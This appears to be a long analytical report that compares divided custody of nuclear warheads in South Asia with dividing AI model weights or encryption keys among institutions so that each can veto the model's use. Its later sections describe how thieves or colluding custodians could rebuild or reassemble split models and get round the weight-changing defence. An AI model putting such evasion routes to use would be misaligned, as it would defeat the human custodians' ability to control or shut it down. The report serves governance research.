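Outsiders do not know whether Pakistan had warheads at any of the bases that India hit, or whether it had moved them away during the 15 days of warning. They also don't know whether either country assembled, dispersed or mated any weapons. They can't infer the answers from the lack of public threats, because a government could assemble warheads underground to avoid sending a public signal.

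South Asian Voices concludes that India may no longer feel able to rely on de-mated weapons if a future crisis escalates quickly. Pakistan has at least as much reason to worry, since its bases were the ones that conventional missiles reached. If either country responds by keeping more warheads mated, the other will have less time to interpret what it sees and more reason to mate its own warheads.

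### The chance that all the parts survive

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon has three necessary parts (a core, an assembly and a delivery system), each stored at a different site. Each site has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. The weapon can be assembled only if all three parts survive, which has a 51.2 per cent chance (0.8³). If the complete weapon were at one site, its chance of surviving would be 80 per cent.

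Spare parts make up for much of the loss. If each part is kept in two independent stores, the chance that both are destroyed is 0.2², or 0.04, so the chance that at least one survives is 0.96. The chance that at least one of every part survives is 0.96³, or about 0.885.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one usable weapon |
|---|---|
| One complete weapon at one site | 0.800 |
| One weapon in three parts at three sites | 0.512 |
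| Two weapons in parts at six sites, parts not interchangeable | 0.762 |
| Two weapons in parts at six sites, parts interchangeable | 0.885 |
| Two complete weapons at two sites | 0.960 |

The third and fourth rows have the same number of sites and parts, but in the fourth row any surviving core fits any surviving assembly and delivery system. This helps only if staff know which stores have survived and can travel between any of them, including pairs that never exchange parts in peacetime.

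These figures assume that the sites survive or fail independently, which is unlikely in a war. Suppose that every core has to cross the same bridge, which also has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The chance of assembling a weapon from the six stores then falls from 0.885 to about 0.71. Adding a third store of each part raises it only to about 0.78, and no number of extra stores can raise it above 0.8, the bridge's own chance of surviving.

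Shared staff and communications have the same effect. If one team of specialists fits all the cores, losing that team stops assembly everywhere. If both core stores wait for an order over the same telephone line, cutting that line stops both, even if neither store has been hit. These dependencies are easy to miss on a map because the stores may be hundreds of kilometres apart.

An intelligent enemy also makes the sites less independent by choosing which ones to attack. Eliminating one kind of part is enough, because a weapon needs all of them. If the enemy concentrates on the two core stores and cuts each store's chance of survival to 50 per cent, the probability that at least one survives is 0.75. Even if the other four stores are as safe as before, the chance of assembling a weapon falls to about 0.69.

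A state can reduce these risks by using separate routes, keeping spare teams and issuing orders in advance. But every extra route and team gives more people access to the parts, and a custodian with orders to release a core if the telephone fails will do so even if the failure is accidental.

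## Telling whether warheads are still kept apart

A government can end separate storage without telling anyone, and its bases and launchers will look much the same after crews have mounted some warheads on missiles or loaded them into a submarine. Three kinds of weapon give governments a reason to do this in peacetime: submarines that go on patrol, missiles sealed in canisters, and short-range missiles meant for use against an invading army.

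### Submarines, canisters and short-range missiles

A missile submarine protects its weapons by hiding. Its crew would have to return to port to collect warheads, and an enemy could find the boat there, so a submarine meant to retaliate from the sea has to leave port with complete weapons. *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, from India's World, summarizes an essay by the analyst Kunal Singh, who argues that India would lose much of the benefit of its three missile submarines if it kept their warheads ashore in peacetime. Loading the warheads during a crisis would be difficult, might look like escalation, and could tempt an enemy to attack the boats before they left harbour.

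A government can still send a submarine out unarmed, to train the crew or impress an opponent. In November 2018 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced the first deterrence patrol of INS Arihant, the country's first missile submarine. An unnamed former admiral told Indian journalists that it had carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Kristensen and Korda, in *Indian nuclear forces*, their assessment for January 2024, considered that unlikely. Patrols give a government a strong reason to mate warheads with missiles, but announcing a patrol doesn't prove that it did.

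A canister is a sealed, climate-controlled tube that protects a missile and serves as its launcher. Crews can drive it to a new site and fire the missile without opening it first. In a 2018 paper cited by India's World, Narang noted that India's defence laboratories described the canistered Agni-V as launchable "from anywhere at anytime". He also pointed to a video of a January 2015 test in which the seal stayed intact until launch. He concluded that India might no longer keep its force disassembled and de-mated.

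Kampani has argued that a canister does not by itself require a mated warhead, and China's experience supports him. China has had road-mobile missiles in canisters since the 2000s, while outside analysts believed that it kept nearly all its warheads in separate storage. Staff can seal a missile without its warhead, then open the canister at a depot when the order comes, fit and check the warhead, and reseal the tube. This uses up much of the time that the canister was meant to save, so a canister makes separation less attractive but does not rule it out. The 2015 video shows that a missile can launch without anyone opening the tube first, but not whether the army seals real warheads inside in peacetime.

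Short-range missiles create a different kind of time pressure. In 2015 Kidwai, the former head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, explained why Pakistan had built the Nasr, a battlefield missile. According to Kristensen and colleagues, he expected India to attack within two to four days with eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops. If Pakistan needed a week to assemble a warhead, as India reportedly did in 1999, the Nasr would be ready too late. If crews can assemble one in a few hours, the warheads could stay in storage until war looks likely, though the trucks carrying them might then have to use roads that Indian aircraft are attacking.

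Russia keeps warheads off its short-range missiles in peacetime, according to *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, handles every warhead that is not on a delivery system. When the order comes, its troops appear to drive the warheads in containers to a meeting point away from the missile base and mount them on the missiles there. At an air base, they keep custody of a bomb until they load it onto an aircraft that is ready to take off, and custody then passes to the flight crew. A missile brigade can therefore be a short drive from its warheads without having custody of them. Pakistan could use the same method for its Nasr missile, but no public source shows whether it does.

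### The estimate of 12 deployed Indian warheads

In June 2026 SIPRI counted about 12 of India's estimated 190 warheads as deployed, after counting the whole arsenal as stored in all its earlier yearbooks. India has been putting missiles in canisters and sending submarines on patrol, which suggests to Kristensen and Korda that it could be moving towards mating some warheads in peacetime. They therefore estimate that India "may have started to deploy a small number" on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. Rana reported SIPRI's warning that the finding came with "considerable uncertainty".

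The figure of 12 probably comes from the number of missiles one submarine can carry. INS Arihant has four launch tubes, and each can hold three short-range K-15 missiles. Kristensen and Korda had already estimated in their 2024 assessment that India had produced 12 warheads for this submarine. If it carried the larger K-4 missile instead, one to a tube, the same reasoning would give four deployed warheads. The estimate depends on a judgement about what the submarine carries on patrol, and nobody has publicly reported seeing warheads loaded aboard.

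The argument about canisters and patrols had also appeared, in almost the same words, in the 2024 assessment. India has since put a second missile submarine into service and fielded the Agni-V, and it commissioned a third submarine in April 2026, after the estimate. These events make armed patrols more plausible but do not show that one took place. Kristensen and Korda also use private conversations with defence officials in their Indian estimates. Such a conversation might explain the change, but outsiders cannot check this.

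The K-15 missile's short range is a reason to doubt that India arms its submarine patrols. The missile can fly about 700 kilometres, but Beijing is roughly 3,200 kilometres from the northern Bay of Bengal. The K-4 could reach that far but still needs more testing. For now, an armed Arihant could threaten Karachi and other targets near Pakistan's coast but not Beijing, so India has less to gain from arming its patrols than it will when the K-4 is ready.

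Many newspapers dropped the qualifications. National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) presented the deployment as established by SIPRI's data, and The Wire's headline, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime*, made the same claim. The Indian Express also reported that India had deployed 12 warheads, but it quoted the sentence about a single submarine. It also quoted SIPRI as saying that China and India "may now occasionally deploy" warheads mounted on missiles, which may be the source of the headlines. Missiles in a submarine's tubes fit that description, but a reader who sees only the headline will probably picture an army launcher. Even India's World, which explains the submarine estimate carefully, opened its article with a photograph of an Agni-V. Kristensen and Korda treat canisters as a sign of where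 India may be heading, but the warheads they describe as deployed are on a submarine.

Some Indian commentators reject the idea that India has changed its policy. In *Understanding SIPRI's Assessment of India's Nuclear Forces*, Parekh (2026), a research intern at a New Delhi institute for the study of air power, objects that the figures come from open sources rather than an Indian declaration. Parekh also argues that loaded tubes are a technical requirement of any deterrence patrol, because a submarine with empty tubes would not deter anyone. On this view, India has moved from low to medium readiness without changing its policy. The analyst Rahul Bedi disagreed, telling the BBC's Hindi service that peacetime deployment would be a striking departure for India. India's defence ministry has not commented.

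Parekh's complaint about the headlines is fair, but his technical argument supports SIPRI's estimate. If every real patrol needs mated warheads, India mates warheads whenever it conducts one. The only disagreement would then be whether to call this a change of policy, which doesn't affect what a crew with complete weapons can do.

### What outsiders can learn from each kind of evidence

Analysts who study separate storage combine several kinds of evidence, each of which leaves something open.

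| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Who has authority, and what the government wants others to believe | Where the warheads are today |
| Interviews with officials | Procedures that no government publishes | Whether the speaker is candid and up to date |
| Launch videos and parades | That a missile exists and how it launches | Whether missiles in service carry warheads |
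| Satellite images | Bunkers, fences, launchers, hulls and convoys | What is inside a bunker, canister or launch tube |

Pakistan is hard to assess because its government has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues caution that Indian officials often have political motives for what they say about Pakistani weapons, that Indian media exaggerate or play down the weapons to suit their audience, and that Pakistani media frequently embellish. Retired officials such as Mubarakmand say more, but their accounts become outdated.

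Satellite images are especially valuable for studying Pakistan's arsenal, but analysts lack reliable information to check them against. Analysts often can't tell whether a base has a nuclear role, a conventional one or both, and a canister looks the same from above whether or not it holds a warhead.

Images may still give indirect evidence, because warheads need more protection than other weapons. At Russia's Soltsy air base, the nuclear store has a rectangular security perimeter that the store for conventional weapons lacks. New fences and guard posts around the missile shelters at an Indian garrison would be a reason to suspect that India had begun to keep mated missiles there. Their absence would be weaker evidence that it had not, since a garrison with strong security might not need to add any.

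Images can show that a depot is suitable for nuclear warheads without showing whether it holds any. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed in December 2024 that his country had "dozens" of Russian nuclear weapons. Images and leaked intelligence suggest that the most likely site is a depot near Asipovichy, which by the end of 2025 had several layers of fencing, a rail transfer site, radiation monitors and air-defence positions. Yet as of January 2026, Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived. Lukashenko's claim and the depot's features make a deployment plausible, but Russia could also have built the depot so that it could deploy warheads there later.

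Tracking movement can reveal more than watching buildings. Podvig notes that satellites can detect the security convoys that accompany nuclear weapons. A convoy travelling from a warhead depot to a submarine base before a patrol would be better evidence that warheads were being mated to missiles than any picture of the submarine. However, a satellite would have to photograph the convoy on the road, and the trucks might be carrying training dummies.

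Analysts also have to check whether their sources are independent. Newspapers around the world reported SIPRI's estimate for India, but these reports count as one piece of evidence because they all rely on SIPRI.

### Inspecting a base for weapons that should not be there

Inspections can reveal more than satellite images, but states are reluctant to let foreigners near their warheads. Podvig proposes that inspectors visit only places from which a state has agreed to remove its warheads. Russia and the United States would move their non-strategic weapons to central storage, away from bases with aircraft or missiles that could deliver them. Inspectors would then check that the stores at those bases held no nuclear weapons.

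The two countries would not have to reveal the number or design of their weapons. They would need to open only a limited number of known sites, including about 35 Russian base-level stores and the six European air bases believed to host American bombs. Proving that a state had no nuclear weapons at all would mean opening almost any building in the country. Podvig keeps the list shorter by assuming that a responsible state stores its warheads in dedicated, guarded facilities except in an extreme crisis. A state willing to hide a few warheads in an ordinary warehouse could defeat the arrangement.

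A state could also bring its warheads back in a crisis, but the return would be deliberate and highly visible. The warheads may have to travel a long way. Russia's Kolosovka store in the Kaliningrad region, for example, is more than 1,000 kilometres from the national depot that supplies it.

To begin an inspection, the inspecting state announces when and where its team will enter the country, but doesn't name the site. After the team arrives, it names the site, and within an hour the host must stop moving any vehicle or container large enough to hold a weapon. This lockdown is a weak safeguard because the host can start clearing every likely site as soon as it receives the first notice. Russia is known to have moved mobile missiles out of a base after such a notice under New START, the treaty with the United States that expired in February 2026. Satellites can reduce the problem, because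 a host that doesn't know exactly when they will pass can't be confident of hiding a convoy.

At the site, the inspectors receive a map that divides the buildings into possible weapon stores and auxiliary buildings. They check the map on foot, choose stores to enter, and select items inside to examine more closely. How they examine an item depends on what kind it is.

| Item | How inspectors check it |
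|---|---|
| Object in plain view, or a container the host will open | Measure it, read its markings or look inside |
| Small closed container | Count neutrons and compare them with the background level |
| Container that could hide shielding | Use a radiation source to test for shielding or fissile material |
| Raised floor vault like those at NATO air bases | Measure it and have the host show that it is empty |

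The neutron count works because plutonium gives off neutrons, but highly enriched uranium gives off very few. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that Pakistan had about 5,300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in early 2024 but only 580 kilograms of plutonium, so a neutron counter could miss many of its warheads. The method should work better in India, since analysts estimate India's arsenal from its stock of plutonium.

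Canistered missiles would be difficult to check in either country. New START allowed inspectors to count neutrons at the front of a missile but did not allow containers during the procedure, because material around the object being inspected might absorb the neutrons. India and Pakistan would have to agree to open their canisters or accept a more intrusive radiation test, and either step might reveal something about the missile. Inspectors would also be unable to check a submarine while it was on patrol.

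### The Menzingen experiment

UNIDIR and its partners tested this kind of inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former air-defence missile site near Menzingen, Switzerland. The site measures about 600 by 400 metres and has 32 hardened bunkers, which makes it comparable in size to an active nuclear weapon store. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts and six observed. The inspectors arrived about 45 hours after the hosts received the first notice. *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment* describes how Open Nuclear Network's analysts obtained commercial satellite images to check that nobody removed anything while the inspectors were travelling, and to compare the site with its map.

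The map caused most of the disputes. The inspectors found a bunker missing from it. The hosts explained that it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it. The inspectors measured the door, photographed it with an instant camera and concluded that the bunker was identical to those listed as possible weapon stores. They also challenged an underground structure that the hosts had marked as auxiliary, and recorded that a row of garages could in principle hold nuclear weapons. Other checks, such as that of a small building that turned out to be a toilet, were quick.

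A host could have hidden warheads in the bunker it refused to open, and the inspectors would have had only a photograph of the door. Under the model rules, a joint commission would then consider the challenge and could open the building to later inspections. Podvig argues that inspections rarely catch a violation directly, and that a host's unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. Relying on that sign is reasonable for a treaty with many inspections over several years, but it would be less help to a government that has to decide within days whether its opponent's warheads have left storage.

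Inspectors may choose only two possible weapon stores to enter, which also limits what they can find. If a host hid weapons in one of 32 bunkers and the inspectors chose at random, they would have about a 6 per cent chance (2 in 32) of finding them. After ten such inspections the chance would be about 48 per cent (1 − 0.9375¹⁰). If the weapons filled eight bunkers, a single inspection would find some about 44 per cent of the time. These odds might deter a state from keeping a full set of weapons at a base, but perhaps not from keeping a few. The experiment did not test random choice, because the script told the inspectors which two bunkers to request.

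For the radiation tests, Swiss soldiers placed containers in four other bunkers, and a Swiss government laboratory put radiation sources in some of them. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes how the teams used neutron and gamma measurements to confirm that selected items were not nuclear weapons. Podvig concludes that the exercise showed the approach was viable in practice. Teams were able to carry out the procedures at a real military site within a day. But there was no nuclear weapon at Menzingen, so the exercise could not show whether the instruments would detect a real one that the hosts had disguised. It also left out the checks inspectors would need to make sure nobody had tampered with the equipment.

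### Control once the warhead is on the missile

Civilian custodians lose their veto when they hand over the warheads for loading, as they would in a crisis. Before a routine patrol, however, they probably do so when nobody is asking to use the weapons. After the handover, control depends on codes, the rules for the crew and communications with the shore.

If the missiles have coded locks, a code held ashore can replace the missing part, though it is uncertain whether India's missiles have such locks. But an attack that destroys the command centre or its transmitters may stop the code from reaching the boat. A government that fears this can keep the code in a safe on board, which lets the crew launch on their own if they can open the safe, or it can require no code from ashore, as Britain does.

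Crew rules can require several officers to act together, each with a separate key. India could also send a scientist from the atomic energy department to sea with one of the keys. The scientist would answer to a different superior, but would live in a submarine with the people the key was meant to restrain. The officers would all see the same message and hear the same captain, so their decisions would be much less independent than those of three organizations in different cities.

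Communications matter more at sea because a submarine has to stay hidden. A crew that receives an order needs a way to confirm that it is genuine, but may be reluctant to transmit a question that could reveal the submarine's position. India's World points out that restricted communications also make a submerged force harder to stand down. Leaders can telephone a truck and call it back to its depot, but a submarine may not receive a recall for hours. If the crew hears nothing, they need standing orders for deciding whether a transmitter has failed or the government has been destroyed.

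Warheads stay mated for less time if patrols are only occasional. Suppose one Indian submarine carrying 12 warheads makes two 30-day patrols a year, and staff return the warheads to storage after each one. The warheads would then be mated for 60 days, or about 16 per cent of the year. With three submarines, India could keep one on patrol at all times, and some warheads would then always be mated.

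## Dividing an AI model's weights among custodians

The custodian of a warhead's core loses its veto when it hands the core over, which may happen weeks before anyone decides to use the weapon. Engineers can divide an AI model's weights so that each custodian keeps its part and runs it on its own computers. Nobody can use the model unless every custodian runs its part, so any of them can veto its use at any time, even halfway through a task.

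### How a divided model runs

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its own weights and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. The layers run in a fixed order, so an engineer can cut the network between two of them and put the blocks on different machines. AI companies already do this inside their data centres, because the largest models don't fit on one chip.

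Suppose four institutions each hold one block. A user's question goes to the first institution, which runs its block and sends the activations to the second. The second and third do the same, and the fourth produces one token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Every token needs another pass through all four blocks, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, and the second institution could stop the model in the middle of a sentence.

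No official can approve 500 passes one by one in a few seconds. Each institution would have to approve them automatically, and its staff would decide only when to switch the approval off. The first institution sees the question and the last sees the answer, but the two in the middle receive only long lists of numbers, so a request for a recipe would look much the same to them as a request for help with a cyberattack. Unless the rules let the middle institutions see questions and answers, they can veto all use of the model but can't pick out the uses they object to.

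Researchers also divide models for other purposes. In *split learning*, organizations train a model together without showing each other their data. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each participant receives only the previous participant's activations, keeps its own weights hidden and passes its output on. The same arrangement can also control use of a model, though the model runs more slowly when the participants are far apart. Earlier systems that spread a 70-billion-weight model over the internet reached about six tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take almost a minute and a half.

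### The 2018 proposal and the cost of replacing a missing part

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed model splitting as a means of control. They asked whether several parties could train a model together so that each had to consent to every pass through it, in both training and use. They preferred splitting to encrypted computation, which was then far too slow for training large networks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists model splitting as an open problem on which there is still relatively little work.

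In the 2018 example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, and neither sees the other's weights. In each training step, Alice runs her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob runs the remaining layers, compares the model's answer with the right one and works out how to adjust his weights. He sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust hers.

Bob could still try to do without Alice by putting a layer of random numbers in place of hers and training the model until it works again. Martic and colleagues call this the problem of *model completion*. They assume the worst case, in which Bob has everything except the missing weights, including all the training data. They measure the hardness of completion as a fraction:

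hardness = training steps needed to restore a level of performance ÷ training steps first needed to reach it

A hardness of 1 means Bob gains nothing over starting from scratch, and a hardness near 0 means Alice's layer gives her almost no control. The level of performance can be the model's best or something lower. For example, if an untrained model gets every answer wrong and the trained one gets 40 per cent wrong, 80 per cent of the improvement means an error rate of 52 per cent.

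In each experiment the researchers trained a model, reset one part of it to random values and trained it again. They used two networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, two programs that play Atari video games and one that acts in the three-dimensional game levels of DeepMind Lab. The table gives the median hardness of restoring full performance with the better of the two main retraining methods.

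| Model and task | Missing part | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Any one of seven layers | 0.39–0.44 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Any one of several layers or groups of layers | 0.34–0.36 |
| A3C, Atari | First layer (8,192 weights) | 0.66 |
| A3C, Atari | Large later layer (1,179,648 weights) | 0.33 |
| Rainbow, Atari | One of the first three layers, play records kept | 0.39–0.52 |
| Rainbow, Atari | One of the first three layers, play records deleted | 0.70–0.71 |
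| IMPALA, DeepMind Lab | Any one of five layers | 0.39–0.51 |

The type and location of the missing weights mattered more than their number. A3C's first layer contains less than 1 per cent of its weights but took twice as much training to replace as the later layer, which contains 93 per cent. Martic and colleagues also compared AlexNets with 7.5 million and 55 million weights, and found no significant difference in how hard the missing weights were to replace. A custodian who receives the biggest block may therefore have the weakest veto. Fissile material is known to be the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to replace, but the designers of a divided model would have to identify the hardest block by experiment.

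The Rainbow results show that custodians may also have to protect training records. While learning, the program stores its last million moves and their outcomes. If Bob has the records of an expert player, his rebuilt model can learn from them instead of rediscovering good play. Deleting the records raised the hardness for two of the three layers from 0.39 to 0.70.

These figures probably overstate the protection. Martic and colleagues call them upper bounds because they tried only a few retraining methods, and faster ones probably exist. Some of the figures may also reflect when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights. At 90 per cent of full improvement, every layer of AlexNet has a hardness of exactly 0.5. The researchers scheduled the first cut for batch 60,000 in the original training and batch 30,000 in the retraining, which is also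 a ratio of 0.5.

Somebody who accepts a slightly worse model needs much less training to restore it. Restoring 80 per cent of the improvement took between 8 and 22 per cent of the steps that the original training took to reach that level for AlexNet, and between 1 and 8 per cent for ResNet50. A thief might need the model's full performance to sell it, but might not need it to use a single dangerous ability.

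Splitting therefore makes a missing part expensive to replace, so the protection it gives depends on the attacker's budget. If a model cost $500 million to train (an invented figure) and hardness is 0.4, replacing the missing layer would cost about $200 million. That would stop a criminal gang but not a large company or a government, which could perhaps afford to train its own model anyway.

### Making saved blocks stop fitting together

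Copying a block of weights leaves the original in place, so a thief could copy the blocks one at a time, over several years, until the set was complete. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against this for models that a large number of strangers train and run together over the internet, each holding one block. A dishonest participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names, saving a different block each time.

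The defence is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. At the end of a block, one computer multiplies its activations by a matrix (a grid of weights), V. At the start of the next block, another computer multiplies the result by a second matrix, U. At regular intervals, the first computer picks a random matrix T, calculates the inverse T⁻¹, which undoes T, and sends both to the second computer. The first computer replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T and T⁻¹. The changes cancel out because VT × T⁻¹U = VU.

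A small example shows why old and new blocks don't work together. Let T be the matrix that turns any pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of first block | V = [1 2; 0 1] | VT = [−2 1; −1 0] |
| Start of second block | U = [1 0; 1 1] | T⁻¹U = [−1 −1; 1 0] |
| Product of the two | [3 2; 1 1] | [3 2; 1 1] |
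| First block's output for the input (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Second block's output | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

The change doesn't affect the final output. But a thief who saved the first block before the change and the second block after it would feed (1, 3) into the new matrix and get (2, −1) instead of (4, 3). The matrices in the smaller language models that the researchers tested have hundreds or thousands of rows and columns, and the thief would have to guess the right T among infinitely many.

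A participant who was present for a change knows its T, and could use it to match blocks saved just before and just after the change. New participants therefore have to wait for two changes before they receive a block. To match blocks saved further apart, the thief would need every T in between.

Theft is harder still with most language models, because part of each layer's input bypasses the layer and rejoins its output. Some weights in every block then depend on the changes at both ends of the block, so the thief has to collect all the blocks within three consecutive changes. If a thief controls a share p of the computers, and the model has S blocks with R copies of each, the chance of success over N changes is roughly (N − 2) × (3pR)^S. For a thief who controls one computer in a thousand, and a model with 20 blocks and ten copies of each, the chance over a million changes is less than one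 in a trillion trillion. Without the changes, the same thief would almost certainly collect every block.

### How well the method worked in tests

Long and colleagues made 10,000 changes to each of two small language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion weights. The models' *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. Rounding errors built up when the computers stored the weights in less precise formats, but applying the changes to a high-precision copy on disk solved the problem. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover only about three and a half days. The researchers' error analysis suggests that the method would last much longer, and institutions could also make changes less often.

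With a change every 30 seconds, Llama ran about 3 per cent slower and needed about 10 per cent more memory on its chips. The researchers also trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with and without the changes. The best type of matrix made almost no difference to the final result and added 1.6 per cent to the training time.

They then tried to repair a Llama model made of mismatched blocks. At first it predicted text no better than a model with random weights. Further training brought its perplexity down to 20, but this took at least 60 per cent of the text needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. That is higher than most of the 2018 figures, though the two experiments are hard to compare because here the thief has every block but none of them fit. The figure is also an upper bound on the protection, since a better repair method might need less text.

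All eight researchers work for Pluralis Research, a company founded by Alexander Long that is developing the method. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $7.6 million from investors. In the company essay *A Third Path*, Long (2025) explains that people will contribute computers only if they can share in the model's earnings, and that there will be no earnings to share if any participant can take the weights. The company therefore has a financial interest in showing that the weights are hard to extract. Long and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and anyone can download Qwen and Llama to repeat the tests. But the researchers simulated the whole arrangement on single machines, so no test has yet covered separate organizations, real networks or attacks on the computers themselves.

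### A few institutions instead of a crowd

The method assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls a small share of a large pool. Long and colleagues consider the risk small if 3pR is below about 0.2. If four institutions hold one block each, each has a quarter of the pool, and 3pR is 0.75. If the software handed out the four blocks at random after every change, as it might with a large pool, the researchers' formula gives a dishonest institution an 88 per cent chance of collecting all four within 20 changes, or about ten minutes.

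Each institution would presumably keep the same block permanently, so a dishonest one could not collect the others by waiting. The changes to the blocks would then protect mainly against outsiders. A thief who broke into one institution in March and another in June would have two blocks that don't fit together, and would have to rob all four at nearly the same time. Nuclear custodians have no equivalent protection, since a stolen core still fits an assembly three months later.

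Permanent custody creates a weakness that a crowd of short-term strangers doesn't have. A stranger who stays for an hour learns only that hour's T matrices, but an institution takes part in every change at the edge of its own block. If its staff secretly keep the matrices instead of deleting them, they can later make old copies of a neighbour's block fit, at least on the side that meets their own. Staff also see the activations that pass through their block every day, and over time an insider might learn from them how to fit mismatched blocks together. Long and colleagues consider that kind of attack impractical and easy to prevent, but they were thinking of participants who stay only briefly.

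A model divided into fewer blocks may also be easier to repair, though the researchers did not measure this. In the 60 per cent test, every layer was a separate block, so no layer fitted its neighbours. Four blocks meet at only three places, and inside each block hundreds of millions of weights or more would still work together, so the repair would probably take less training.

Changing the weights does not protect against custodians who agree to cheat. If all four pool their current blocks, each can keep a copy of the complete, working model and run it without the others, which would end the arrangement for good. The equivalent conspiracy among India's three nuclear custodians would produce only one weapon, which they could use once.

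Splitting also makes inspection harder. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from examining or disabling the weights, which could help those who want to run harmful AI services that no one can shut down. With four institutions as custodians, any one of them could still disable the model by switching off its block. But a safety institute that held a single block could not check the whole model for dangerous behaviour by studying its weights. It would have to test the model from outside, with the other custodians' cooperation, or persuade them to assemble it for inspection, which would create the complete copy they were trying to avoid.

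### When a custodian fails or refuses

The model runs only if all four institutions take part. If each one's computers are available 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, the model works about 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴) and is out of service for about 14 days a year. A hospital or power company that relied on the model would want spare copies of each block. Whether a custodian could still stop the model by refusing to run its block would then depend on who keeps the spares.

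| Who holds the second block | If the second institution's main site fails | If the second institution refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The second institution, at one site | The model stops | The model stops |
| The second institution, at two sites | The model keeps running | The model stops |
| The second institution and a fifth one | The model keeps running | The model keeps running |

The second arrangement protects against accidents and keeps the veto. It doesn't help if a court closes the institution or an enemy destroys both its sites. The third arrangement covers those cases, but the second institution then loses its veto, much as the atomic agency lost its veto over the three-part bomb when the air force obtained a spare core.

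Changing the weights also makes spare copies harder to maintain. A copy on a disconnected disk is safe from hackers, but it stops fitting the other blocks after the next change. To keep it usable, the institution must either connect it for every change or store the T matrices, which a thief could then steal. Changing the weights once a month instead of every 30 seconds would make backups easier, but it would give a thief a month to collect a matching set of blocks.

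If a custodian destroys its block and there is no spare, the others can try to train a replacement. Martic and colleagues' hardness measure also indicates how much training this would take. If hardness is 0.05, the others can soon replace a block that a custodian withholds, so its veto is brief. If hardness is 0.7, the veto is strong, but a fire that destroys one block could undo most of the original training. Martic and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately make a model easier or harder to complete. Institutions that trust each other but fear accidents should want it to be easy, and rivals should want it to be hard.

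A custodian's refusal can come too late, as it can with a nuclear weapon. Refusing can stop the next pass through the model but can't take back answers that users have already received. If the model has written software that now runs elsewhere, that software can keep running without any of the four blocks.

### Copies made before the division

A company that divides a finished model and gives the blocks to four institutions still has the original unless it deletes that copy. It will probably also have backups and versions saved during training, and staff may have copied the weights to other machines for testing. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model without the custodians. Changing the custodians' blocks afterwards doesn't affect that copy, because its own parts still fit together.

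The company can promise to delete every copy of the weights, and inspectors can watch it erase the ones they know about, but they can't prove that there are no others. Podvig's inspection scheme avoids a similar problem with warheads by checking only specific military bases, but a file of weights doesn't need a guarded bunker and may fit on a few disks.

Training the model in pieces from the start would avoid the problem. Long argues that if the participants hold separate blocks throughout training, the complete model never exists in any one place, so there is no original to delete. In March 2025 he described training of this kind over ordinary internet connections as an unsolved research problem. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues called it well established and cited a public training run. It would be easier for a few institutions with fast links between their data centres than for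 a large group of strangers. But the institutions would have to agree on how to divide the model before anyone knew what it could do, and the method would not help with models that companies have already trained.

Even if a model's weights were never all in one place, its users can record its answers and train another model to imitate them. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which people copied parts of models, or some of their abilities, by sending them queries. Custodians could limit such copying by restricting who may send queries and how many. The first and last institutions are best placed to notice it, because they see the queries and the answers.

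## Dividing the keys to an AI model

A company can also keep a model's weights in one piece, encrypt the file and divide the key among custodians. Once enough custodians agree, the model runs at full speed on one set of computers, whereas a model divided by layers among institutions has to pass data between them for every word of an answer. Backups are simpler too. Copies of the encrypted file are useless without the key, so the company can store several without weakening any custodian's veto.

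A key is also much smaller than a model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says the weights of large models are in the range of terabytes, while a common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long and fits on a card. But cutting the key into pieces would be a poor way to divide it. If four custodians each held eight bytes, any three who combined their pieces would have only eight bytes left to guess, and a well-funded attacker could try every possibility.

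### How Shamir's method divides a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called secret sharing, in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any single point.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The person dividing the key picks another number at random, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The key is the line's value at x = 0. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, and 13 becomes 2. Each custodian receives the line's value at a different value of x.

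| Custodian | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

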